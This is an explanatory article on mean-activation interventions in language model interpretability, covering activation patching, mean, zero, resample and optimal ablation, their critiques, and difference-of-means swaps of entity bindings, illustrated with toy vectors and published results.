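# Mean-activation interventions and the choice between accuracy and logit metrics in language model interpretability

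## What changing a model's activations can show

In a mean-activation intervention, an experimenter replaces one part of a language model's internal state with an average, or shifts it by the difference between two averages, then lets the computation continue and measures how the output changes. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a trained network computes and how, use these experiments to find which parts of a model carry a given piece of information. The size of the measured change, and sometimes whether any change appears at all, depends on which inputs go into the average and on whether the experimenter scores the output by counting right answers or by looking at the numbers from which the model derives its answers.

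### From text to logits

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the units of text in the model's vocabulary. A common word such as "Paris" is often a single token, while a rarer word is often split into several. Nearly all current models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a transformer's computation as a long series of additions. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at a single position. Both add their output to the current position's vector, and later layers take the sum as input.

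Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and liken it to a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, but the stream itself does no processing. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so an edit to the stream at one layer should reach the layers above. The word "activation" covers any of these vectors, from the output of one attention head to the whole residual stream at one layer and token position.

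After the last layer, a matrix multiplication (the "unembedding") turns the residual stream at the final position into one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and log probabilities of about −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. The top two logits differ by 2, and so do their log probabilities, because taking the log of softmax subtracts the same term from every logit. This difference makes the first token about 7.4 times as probable as the second. Adding 1 to all three logits would not change any probability, so only differences between logits affect the output.

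Because the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum of contributions from the embedding and from every attention head and feed-forward block (ignoring a normalisation step that rescales the stream). A single head can add 1 to the logit of "Mary" whatever the other heads are doing, but how much that changes the probability of "Mary" depends on what the other heads contribute.

### One intervention, in order

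Researchers call the basic procedure activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it by asking how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experiment goes like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the respect under study. "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps everything else.
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save an activation, for instance the output of the feed-forward block in one layer.
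3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, and on reaching that layer overwrite the activation with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with those from an untouched run on the Colosseum prompt.

If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating the experiment for every layer shows which layers carry that information.

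The choice of prompts determines what information the experiment can locate in the model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that comparing the Colosseum sentence with an Italian version would show where the model stores the language of the prompt, while comparing prompts that end in "the city of" and "the country of" would show where it stores which fact the prompt asks for. A component that responds only to what the two prompts share will show no effect, however much the model relies on it.

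The quantity that comes out of the experiment is a difference between two runs:

$$\text{effect} = S(\text{output with the change}) - S(\text{output without it}),$$

usually averaged over many prompts. *S* is some score of the output. Suppose that in the untouched run the logit of "Rome" exceeds that of "Paris" by 4, and that after the overwrite it exceeds it by 1. With the logit gap as the score, the effect is −3. With a score that only records whether "Rome" beats "Paris", the effect is zero.

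So every result depends on the value inserted (here an activation from another prompt, elsewhere zeros or a mean) and the score used to measure the effect. The effect also depends on how the inserted value differs from the one it replaces. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested two ways of corrupting a prompt and several scores on tasks that other researchers had already analysed. Changing either the corruption method or the score changed which attention heads came out as important.

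Even when both choices are made well, the resulting number can support only limited claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), sorts claims about models using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with associations at the bottom, effects of interventions in the middle, and counterfactuals about a particular case at the top. Patching provides evidence for the middle rung, in the form of an average change in a chosen score over a set of prompts. If overwriting an activation makes a model refuse more requests, the experimenter may conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect carries over to new kinds of prompt. In a pilot study, the same group annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability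 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to the findings.

### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Patching can run in either direction between a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. In *noising*, the experimenter puts an activation from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one. If the behaviour breaks, that is evidence that the replaced activation was necessary for it. In *denoising*, the experimenter puts an activation from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one. If the behaviour returns, that is evidence that the clean activation was sufficient to restore it.

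Noising and denoising are not symmetric, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit of three components, A, B and C, in which only C connects to the output. On the clean prompt, A and B both carry the right signal, and on the corrupted prompt neither does. If C needs both signals (an AND gate), noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them does not restore it, because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one signal (an OR gate), noising only one of them does no damage, because the other still supplies the signal, while denoising either one restores the behaviour.

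| Circuit | Noising breaks the behaviour at | Denoising restores the behaviour at |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A, B and C | C only |
| C = A OR B | C only | A, B and C |

An experimenter who ran only one of the two tests would miss two of the three components in one of these circuits, and could not tell from the result which kind of circuit it was.

A second made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows why a positive result also needs careful interpretation. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer converts the combination into a higher logit for "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, and restoring it is enough to restore the behaviour completely. The neuron is still only part of the mechanism, because its saved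 value came from a run in which everything below it was clean and so already reflects the effects of the head and the embeddings.

Both kinds of gate have counterparts in real models. A head that depends on the output of an earlier head behaves like an AND gate, and redundant heads behave like an OR gate. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found redundancy in GPT-2 small, where some attention heads copy the right name to the output only when the experimenter has disabled the heads that normally do so. Noising the normal heads therefore understates their importance. The compensation seems to be partial, since Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup heads made up about 70% of the lost logit boost, which would leave 30% of the effect visible.

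Joshi and colleagues endorse testing in both directions but consider it only a step towards establishing necessity. On their account, a component was necessary for a particular input if the output would have been different without it, and claiming this requires a model of what stays fixed when the component is removed. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a neural network can run the same input again with the component removed, but researchers still have to choose a replacement value and decide whether later components may react to the change.

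Current work reports sufficiency and necessity separately. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tests features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents activations as combinations of a few active directions. To test sufficiency, the experiment injects the features into neutral inputs and records the net share of examples whose predicted relation switches to the target. To test necessity, it removes the features from inputs that express the relation and records the share whose prediction leaves the right class. The predictions come from a probe, a classifier that takes the model's activations as input, so these numbers measure what the probe can detect and not directly what the model would write.

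### Two tasks

Indirect object identification (IOI) is one of two small tasks that recur in the literature on scoring interventions. The model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues chose the task because a simple procedure solves it: collect the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The prompt is also easy to corrupt in a controlled way. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and substituting three unrelated names leaves no right answer.

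GPT-2 small does the task well, but its measured performance depends on the metric. Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a gap of that size corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because many words other than the two names can follow "to". Those words take a share of the probability without affecting the comparison between "Mary" and "John".

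The capitals task comes from *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). The prompt begins with an instruction to answer briefly from the context, followed by two sentences of context, "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". It ends with the question "Which city does Bob live in?" and the start of an answer, "Bob lives in the city of". The next token should be "Bangkok". To produce it, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and retrieve Thailand's capital, which the prompt never mentions. Feng and Steinhardt call the people entities, the countries attributes, and the connection between an entity and its attribute binding. The pairing is new in each prompt, so the model can't have learned it in training, and the binding must be somewhere in the activations. All the names, countries and capitals are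 one token long, which gives the experimenter a definite position to edit.

### What "belief" means here

Feng and Steinhardt edit the residual stream at a chosen token in all layers at once. In one experiment, they run the model on a second context with different people and countries, then copy the activations of its first country, say Italy, into the original context in place of those for "France". They hold the rest of the context's activations at their original values, so the change cannot alter the later ones for Bob and Thailand. In ordinary patching, later parts of the computation do respond to the change. Holding the other activations fixed suits the narrower question of which stored activations the model uses when it answers, leaving aside how it built them.

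After this edit, a question about Alice makes the Italian answer likely, and a question about Bob still gets the Thai one. Feng and Steinhardt say that the model now *believes* a context in which Alice lives in the capital of Italy and Bob in the capital of Thailand, although neither prompt contained that pair of sentences. They mean that the model's answers match that context. They call a model *confused* when no context fits its answers, for example when its accuracy on a choice between two attributes falls to around 50%. They say in a footnote that they use "believes" for brevity, and that they neither claim nor assume that language models have beliefs in the sense that humans do.

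This shorthand makes it easy to state what an edit did. If the model keeps its original beliefs, the edited activation played no causal part in the task. If it fully adopts the beliefs of the second context, that one activation held all the information the task needed. Feng and Steinhardt consider both extremes implausible, and the mixed result with Alice and Italy supports them. But the definition depends on first deciding what counts as the model's answer. For example, an edited model might give "Rome" a probability of 0.30 and "Paris" 0.28 when asked about Alice. Judged by the higher-ranked city, it believes that Alice lives in Rome, although the two probabilities are nearly equal. Feng and Steinhardt use average log probabilities in some experiments and a calibrated form of accuracy in others.

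## Computing a mean activation and putting it in place of the original

Mean ablation is activation patching with an average as the inserted value. The experimenter runs the model on a set of inputs, averages the activation of interest over them, and overwrites the activation with that average while the model processes a test prompt. If *a(x)* is the activation on input *x* and the averaging set contains *n* inputs, the replacement is

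$$\bar a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i), \qquad F(x) = M\big(x \mid do(a = \bar a)\big).$$

Here *M* is the model and *F(x)* is the output of the altered run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, take the *do* notation from causal inference, where it means setting a quantity directly and letting everything that depends on it change accordingly. Each coordinate of the vector gets its own average, as does each group of activations that the experiment distinguishes, such as each token position. Scoring works as in any other patching experiment.

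This procedure leaves many choices to the researcher. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same combination of component size, connection type, replacement value, token positions, patching direction and set of ablated components.

### What the average keeps

A made-up example shows why it matters which activations we average. Suppose an activation has three coordinates and is the sum of a country vector and a slot vector, where the slot records whether the country comes first or second in the prompt. The country vectors are (4, 0, 0) for France and (0, 4, 0) for Thailand, and the slot vectors are (0, 0, 1) for the first slot and (0, 0, 3) for the second.

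| | First slot | Second slot | Average over slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (4, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 3) | (4, 0, 2) |
| Thailand | (0, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 3) | (0, 4, 2) |
| Average over countries | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 3) | (2, 2, 2) |

Averaging over countries gives (2, 2, 1) for the first slot and (2, 2, 3) for the second. Anyone who knew the code could tell the slot from these vectors, but not the country. Averaging over slots gives (4, 0, 2) and (0, 4, 2), which identify the country but not the slot. Averaging over everything gives (2, 2, 2), which identifies neither.

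According to Miller and colleagues, mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the averaging set and preserves the information that is constant across it. This makes it useful for isolating a narrow task. If every input in the set is an English sentence about where somebody lives, the average preserves whatever the component contributes to handling such sentences in general, and the experiment tests only the part that differs from one sentence to the next.

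*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, writes the same idea as a decomposition. The output of head *h* at position *t* is a reference mean plus a deviation that depends on the input:

$$a_{h,t}(x) = \mu_{h,t} + \delta_{h,t}(x).$$

Mean ablation removes only an activation's deviation from the mean. When France is in the first slot and we average over countries, the activation (4, 0, 1) is the sum of the mean (2, 2, 1) and the deviation (2, −2, 0). Replacing the activation with zeros removes both the mean and the deviation.

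In this rule, "constant" means constant across the averaging set, regardless of what the experimenter intended. If every prompt in the set puts France first and Thailand second, the average for the first slot is (4, 0, 1), which is the original French activation. The ablation then has no effect on a test prompt with France in the first slot, and the component looks irrelevant even though it may carry information about the country.

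No input in the example produces the average (2, 2, 1). Every real activation in the table has one country coordinate at 4 and the other at 0, so the later layers have never received two half-strength countries at once. Subtracting one slot's average from the other's cancels the countries and leaves (0, 0, 2). A mean-difference intervention adds this kind of vector, which avoids putting the blend of countries into the model.

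### Which inputs, positions and components

For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over the corrupted prompts with three unrelated names, which keep the sentence templates but have no right answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also averages over the corrupted inputs of the task under study when it uses mean ablation to check its main results. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) averages over a much broader set, the text the model was trained on. Its models are small and trained on Python code, so the averages keep only what is common to Python code in general.

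The breadth of the dataset used to compute the mean changes what the experiment tests. In a LessWrong post with the same title as their paper, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller and colleagues advised zero ablation for anyone who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides that a name should come next, and mean ablation for anyone who wants the circuit that picks the right name once the model has decided that. A commenter objected that a mean over web text should work as well as zeros for including the first mechanism, and that the term "mean ablation" is underspecified without a dataset. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise. Their advice does hold for a mean over IOI-style prompts, because a name should come next in all of them.

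The averaging set can also differ systematically from the test prompts. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies adapting models to low-resource languages, replaces the outputs of attention heads with their mean activations on the source language. On text in another language, this removes the head's own contribution and inserts its typical contribution to source-language text. The mean preserves a constant part of the head's output only if the test prompt shares that constant.

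The mean can be taken separately at each token position or over all positions together. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) takes a separate mean at each position over its corrupted inputs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) pools all positions of 96 IOI prompts into one mean per head, which corresponds to (2, 2, 2) in the toy example. Pooling this way removes information about position as well as the names.

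Averaging by position is appropriate only if position 5 holds the same kind of word in every prompt, and likewise for the other positions. The IOI dataset has 15 sentence templates, and a position that holds a name in one may hold a verb in another. One remedy is to compute a separate mean for each template. The replacement then still carries information about the test prompt's template, but this is harmless if the template doesn't affect the answer.

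When prompts differ in length, counting positions from the end may work better than counting from the start. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, needed this because they gave Llama 3 models the same arithmetic as symbols, Python code and word problems. In all three formats the model gives its answer as a single token right after the prompt, so they aligned the prompts on the final token, averaged the activations of each neuron and attention head at each distance from it, and stored the averages in a "mean cache". If one prompt is 6 tokens long and another is 20, counting from the start would match the answering position in the first with a position partway through a story in the second, while counting from the end matches the two answering positions. The alignment is presumably looser further back in a word problem, where different stories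 have different words at the same distance from the end.

Naganna and colleagues built the cache from pairs of numbers that don't occur in their evaluation prompts. If the test prompt is one of the *n* inputs being averaged, the replacement contains 1/*n* of the activation that the experimenter is trying to delete. This hardly matters with a thousand inputs, but with four, a quarter of the original activation remains.

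The mean of a small set of inputs is also noisy. If a coordinate has standard deviation σ across inputs, the average of *n* independent inputs typically misses the true mean by σ/√*n*. In the toy example, σ is 2 for each country coordinate, so the typical error is 1 with four inputs and 0.2 with a hundred. Four randomly chosen prompts have only a three in eight chance of containing two French and two Thai ones. Three French prompts and one Thai prompt give a mean of (3, 1, 1), which still leans towards France. Miller and colleagues suspect that the IOI circuit's measured score rose with the size of the averaging set because noisy means push the model towards particular wrong answers, whereas less noisy ones only destroy information. They also noticed that the official open-source code for IOI divides the requested number of prompts among the templates, so with 15 templates, a request for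 60 prompts would leave only 4 for each template's mean.

The experimenter can replace a component's output everywhere, so that every later layer receives the average. The experimenter can also replace it along a single edge, so that one chosen later component receives the average and all others still receive the original. Miller and colleagues also describe replacing whole paths from input to output, but this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

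Researchers can mean-ablate the proposed circuit to test whether the task needs it, or mean-ablate everything outside the circuit to test whether the circuit is enough. The result of the second test depends heavily on how much of the model is ablated. Naganna and colleagues ablate every feed-forward neuron outside their arithmetic circuit, at every token position, but only from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B upwards. All attention heads and the earlier neurons keep their original activations. A good score in that test shows that the chosen neurons suffice among the late feed-forward neurons when the rest of the model works normally.

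### Zeros, noise and other people's activations

Zero ablation is simpler because it needs no averaging set, but zero is an arbitrary value for most components. Heimersheim and Nanda call the mean "slightly more principled" because an activation of zero has no special meaning. In the toy example, zero ablation would delete the slot along with the country and leave a vector at least as unlike the model's usual activations as (2, 2, 1).

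Some researchers still use zeros. *Thinking Sparks!* does so because the feasible versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in preliminary experiments. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs something in the head's full output, which includes a constant part.

"Gaussian noise" can refer to several procedures. The original version, from work on how models recall facts, adds random noise to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, which produces a corrupted run without anyone having to write a corrupted prompt. Because the noise is added to the original embedding, some of the embedding's information can survive. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly below the usual level. *Conditional Co-Ablation* instead replaces the whole activation with a random draw from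 a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation in each dimension as the real activations.

Resample ablation replaces an activation with one that the model produced on another input. If France is in the first slot, a draw from the first-slot activations gives (4, 0, 1) or (0, 4, 1). The later layers process both vectors in normal runs. But the second specifically encodes Thailand, so if the model answers "Bangkok" after this replacement, the intervention has both removed the information about France and added false information about Thailand.

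### The constant that does least damage

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) base a method on this distinction between two ways that replacing an activation can hurt the model. *Deletion* removes information about the input, while *spoofing* introduces false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one, or create a conflict with the remaining activations that never arose in training. Li and Janson argue that a measure of a component's importance should capture only deletion.

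An ablation is total if the replacement activation is statistically independent of the test input, and partial otherwise. Replacing the activation with zeros, a fixed mean or the activation from a randomly drawn input is a total ablation. Adding noise to the original activation is partial, and so is using the activation from a corrupted version of the same prompt, because that version still shares most of its words with the original. A mean chosen to match the prompt's template is also partial, since it depends on which template the prompt uses.

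All total ablations delete the same thing, namely everything the activation conveyed about the input. If one of them hurts performance more than another, Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing. The best estimate of deletion is then the replacement that hurts least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big).$$

*M<sub>A</sub>(x, a)* is the model's output on *x* with component *A* set to the constant *a*, *D* is the set of task prompts, and *L* measures how far the altered output is from the original model's output. In the circuit experiments, *L* is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

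No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than this constant. Let *g(a)* be the expected loss when the component is always set to *a*, so that this constant minimizes *g*. A method that draws its replacement at random, independently of the input, has an expected loss equal to the average of *g(a)* over its draws, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Zero and mean ablation are the special case in which every draw gives the same value.

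The optimal constant *a\** has no formula, so Li and Janson start from the task mean and improve it by gradient descent. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this constant did far less damage than the older methods. The last column of this comparison shows the damage for the median component.

| Method | Replacement for France in the first slot | Loss under optimal ablation, as a share of this method's loss |
|---|---|---|
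| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | 11.1% |
| Mean | (2, 2, 1), averaging over countries | 33.0% |
| Resample | (4, 0, 1) or (0, 4, 1) | 17.7% |
| Optimal | the constant that changes the model's output least | 100% |

By this accounting, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and more than four fifths from resampling came from what the replacement added rather than what it removed. Of the three older methods in the table, mean ablation came closest to the optimum.

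The gap also affects judgements about circuits. When Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits with 1,000 edges and replaced everything outside them, the loss with optimal constants was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled activations. It was also 32% lower than with activations from a matched prompt with different names, although those activations can leak information about the test prompt. The circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand also compared better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss. Under the other methods, automatic search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the hand-built one. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the older methods' loss figures for the hand-built circuit included damage done by the replacements.

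Li and Janson used the same idea to sharpen an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which hides the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The model normally gave the right answer a probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered this to 12.3%, and replacing them with a trained constant lowered it to 8.7%. Restoring the original activations of attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no window of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which probably matter little for this step, recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

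With an optimal constant, the experimenter can measure how well the model could have done without the component, which is what Li and Janson set out to do. This is a generous test of a circuit, because the constants are trained on the task and may put the remaining components in more favourable conditions than any ordinary run would.

### The output at the mean is not the mean output

In a reply on the LessWrong post, Miller and colleagues said they saw a reason to prefer mean ablation to resampling, since a resampled activation biases the model towards one particular corrupted output. They were answering a commenter who had asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as a version of resampling that takes less compute, which is how many people think of it. They said resampling takes no more compute, because both methods just overwrite activations. The commenter then explained that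 he had been thinking of a procedure that does take more, in which the experimenter tries every corrupted input and averages the results.

His notation makes the difference clear. Let *f(x, y)* be the output when the intact part of the model works on input *x* and the replaced activations have the value *y*. Then

$$\text{mean ablation} = f\big(x, \mathbb{E}[y]\big), \qquad \text{full resampling} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x, y)\big].$$

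A single resampled run gives *f(x, y)* for one draw of *y*. The commenter regarded mean ablation and the single draw as two approximations to the full average that take less compute. Averaging single-draw results over many test prompts gets closer to the full average, but averaging mean-ablation results does not, because mean ablation averages *y* before applying *f* instead of averaging the outputs of *f*.

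The two expressions agree for every distribution of *y* only if *f* is linear in *y* (up to an added constant), and a transformer's later layers are not. For example, the layer after the toy activation might have two neurons, one that outputs max(0, *a*₁ − 3) and detects France, and another that outputs max(0, *a*₂ − 3) and detects Thailand. On every real input, one outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, so their sum is always 1, and so is its average over resampled inputs. At the mean activation (2, 2, 1), both neurons output 0, so later layers receive a combination that no country produces.

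Even when the path to the logits is linear, mean ablation and resampling can give different results on some metrics. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits in half the resampled runs and trails by 1 in the other half, while mean ablation gives the average, a lead of 1. The average logit difference is then 1 under both methods, but accuracy is 100% with mean ablation and 50% with resampling. If there are only two candidates, the right answer's average probability is about 0.73 with mean ablation and 0.61 with resampling.

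Miller and colleagues report a gap in the same direction on a task where the model names which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the components that recall the sport, accuracy was 33% with mean activations and 0% with resampled ones. They explain that the mean made the model guess, while each resampled activation steered it to a specific wrong sport.

### The case against means, and a reply

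The most detailed criticism of mean ablation comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022). Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model's behaviour. If the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, the experimenter replaces its activation with one from another randomly chosen input, and performance should not drop. An appendix to the paper gives three reasons for not using zeros or means to test a claim that a component doesn't matter.

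They point out that the mean may lie outside the range of activations the model ever produces, as (2, 2, 1) does. The altered model might then perform better or worse than it should for reasons unrelated to the claim.

The second reason is that the direction of the error can depend on the test data. They imagine a model that predicts a number and happens to predict larger ones when a certain module's activation is set to its mean, a state that never occurred in training. The module is irrelevant on the test data. If the model's predictions are usually too high, mean ablation makes them worse and the module looks important, but if they are usually too low, mean ablation improves them.

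The third objection is that a constant can hide a model's dependence on a component's variation. Suppose developers trained a model with dropout, which randomly sets parts of a network to zero during training. The model normally uses modules 1 and 2, but falls back on module 3 when module 2 is off. Setting module 2 to zero (which is also its mean in this example) triggers the fallback, so performance barely changes and module 2 appears to do nothing. With a resampled activation, module 2 still appears to be on but feeds wrong values into the computation. Performance then drops, which shows that the model was using module 2.

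Gao and colleagues were aware of these objections when they chose mean ablation. They train transformers in which most weights are zero, then search for the smallest set of neurons and channels that can perform a simple Python task with everything else frozen at its mean. They concede that this test is strictly weaker than resampling, and that resampling was much harder for their circuits to pass in early experiments. They argue that the weakness does little harm in their setting. Pushing activations outside their normal range matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant parts, and in that case it should usually hurt performance and make the circuit look worse than it is. Unpredictable effects add noise but are unlikely to make the explanation look better on average. To address the third objection, they also ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact, and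 performance collapses. In the dropout example, this check would catch a circuit that wrongly left out module 2, provided module 3 could still stand in for the removed parts.

They also argue that patching from a matched prompt can miss part of a circuit that their mean activations reveal. In one of their tasks, the model must continue with `.add` if a variable holds a set and `+=` if it holds a string. Each pair of prompts uses the same variable name and differs only in how the code initialises the variable. The model solves the task by copying the name to the place where the variable receives its value, and later using the name to look that value up. Patching between the two prompts leaves the name unchanged, so the copying step does not show up as part of the circuit. Using a mean over general Python code removes the name, so the task succeeds only if the circuit includes the copying step.

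This is a good argument against matched pairs, but not against causal scrubbing, which resamples from random inputs and would disrupt the name too. Using a broad range of replacement inputs exposes the copying step, and an experimenter can do that with either method.

The claim that off-range activations rarely make a circuit look better than it is also weakens when an algorithm chooses what to ablate. Lucky errors should be rare for a circuit fixed in advance, but a search over thousands of possible ablations can find them. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reimplemented the pruning method and tested it on a nonsense task, in which the correct word was "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Drori had switched to zero ablation early in the project because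 it usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, though this would have taken around 100 nodes for the task of matching a pronoun to a name.

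## Changing which attribute belongs to which entity by adding a difference of means

Feng and Steinhardt's "mean intervention" adds the difference between two means to an activation and leaves the rest of its contents in place, rather than replacing the activation with a mean. In the capitals task, they used it to make a model answer as if Alice lived in the capital of Thailand and Bob in the capital of France, the reverse of the prompt. An ablation can show that the model needs an activation, but producing a specific wrong answer also requires knowing something about how the activation encodes the information.

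### A label for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt hypothesize that the model gives each pair a label, which they call a binding ID. "Alice" and "France" share one ID, "Bob" and "Thailand" share another, and when a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches his. The first pair has one ID in every prompt, whatever name and country it contains, and the second pair has another.

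Before looking at the activations in detail, Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the ID was just a token's location in the prompt. The LLaMA and Pythia models they studied use rotary position embeddings, which supply position information inside each attention layer instead of adding it to the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore make a stored activation appear to sit elsewhere in the prompt without altering the activation. Feng and Steinhardt used this to move the two names past each other, and then the two countries. If the model had matched names to countries by location, exchanging the locations should have exchanged the answers. The log probabilities barely changed for the names. For the countries they changed a little, in a gradual trend that Feng and Steinhardt attributed to a general bias towards later attributes. Most of the binding information must therefore be in the activations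 themselves.

The simplest way for an activation to hold both a country and a label is to add them:

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k), \qquad \Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k).$$

Γ<sub>A</sub>(*a, k*) is the activation of attribute *a* in pair *k*, counting pairs from 0. The content vector *f<sub>A</sub>(a)* depends only on the attribute, and the binding vector *b<sub>A</sub>(k)* depends only on the pair. Entities have their own content and binding vectors, so a name and a country can share an ID without containing the same vector. In the earlier toy example, France in the first slot was (4, 0, 1), the sum of the country vector (4, 0, 0), which corresponds to *f*, and the slot vector (0, 0, 1), which corresponds to *b*.

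### Estimating the vector to add

No experiment can recover *b(k)* on its own from these activations. If we added some constant vector to every *b* and subtracted it from every *f*, all the activations would stay the same. Differences between binding vectors don't have this problem, so Feng and Steinhardt work with

$$\Delta_A(k) = b_A(k) - b_A(0) = \mathbb{E}\big[Z_{A_k}(c)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Z_{A_0}(c')\big],$$

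where *Z<sub>A<sub>k</sub></sub>(c)* is the activation of the *k*-th attribute in a randomly sampled context *c*, and *c′* is another such context. The content vectors average out to the same thing in both terms and cancel. In the toy example, Δ(1) is the difference between the two slot averages, (0, 0, 2). Adding it to France in the first slot gives (4, 0, 3), exactly the vector for France in the second slot.

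The country components cancel only if each country is equally common in both slots. Suppose France fills the first slot in three quarters of the sampled contexts and the second slot in one quarter. The averages become (3, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 3), and their difference is (−2, 2, 2). Adding that to (4, 0, 1) gives (2, 2, 3), so the edit changes the slot but also moves the country halfway from France to Thailand. Random sampling causes a milder version of the same error. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples, which in the toy example would leave a typical error of about 0.13 in each country coordinate, compared with a slot difference of 2.

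A mean difference also includes everything else that differs on average between the slots. For example, only the second country comes after a complete sentence about somebody else. Calling Δ a difference of *binding* vectors is therefore an interpretation that needs support from the swap experiment.

### The swap

With two pairs in the context, the attribute swap makes two edits:

$$Z_{A_0} \to Z_{A_0} + \Delta_A(1), \qquad Z_{A_1} \to Z_{A_1} - \Delta_A(1).$$

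If the additive hypothesis is right, "France" now carries the second label and "Thailand" the first. The experiment runs as follows:

1. The model processes the context, and the experimenter saves the residual stream at every layer and token position.
2. The experimenter makes the two edits to the saved activations, using a separate Δ for each layer.
3. All other saved activations keep their original values.
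4. The model processes the question with the edited context in place of the original, and the experimenter compares the scores of the two capitals.

As in the experiment with Italy, the freezing in step 3 keeps an edit to "France" from altering the later activations for Bob and Thailand.

The entity swap does the same to the names and to the token after each name, because Feng and Steinhardt found that this token also carries the name's label. In "Alice lives in", editing only "Alice" would leave the old label on "lives", and the model would have two conflicting labels for the same person.

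### What the results rule out

Feng and Steinhardt ran the swaps on LLaMA-30b and measured how often the model's answers agreed with the original context. They report median-calibrated accuracy, which corrects for a general preference for one of the attributes. Choosing between the two attributes at random would score 0.50.

| Condition | Question about the first entity | Question about the second entity |
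|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attribute swap | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Entity swap | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both swaps | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors on attributes | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors on entities | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors on both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The unedited run establishes that the model can do the task, without which a low score after an edit would mean little.

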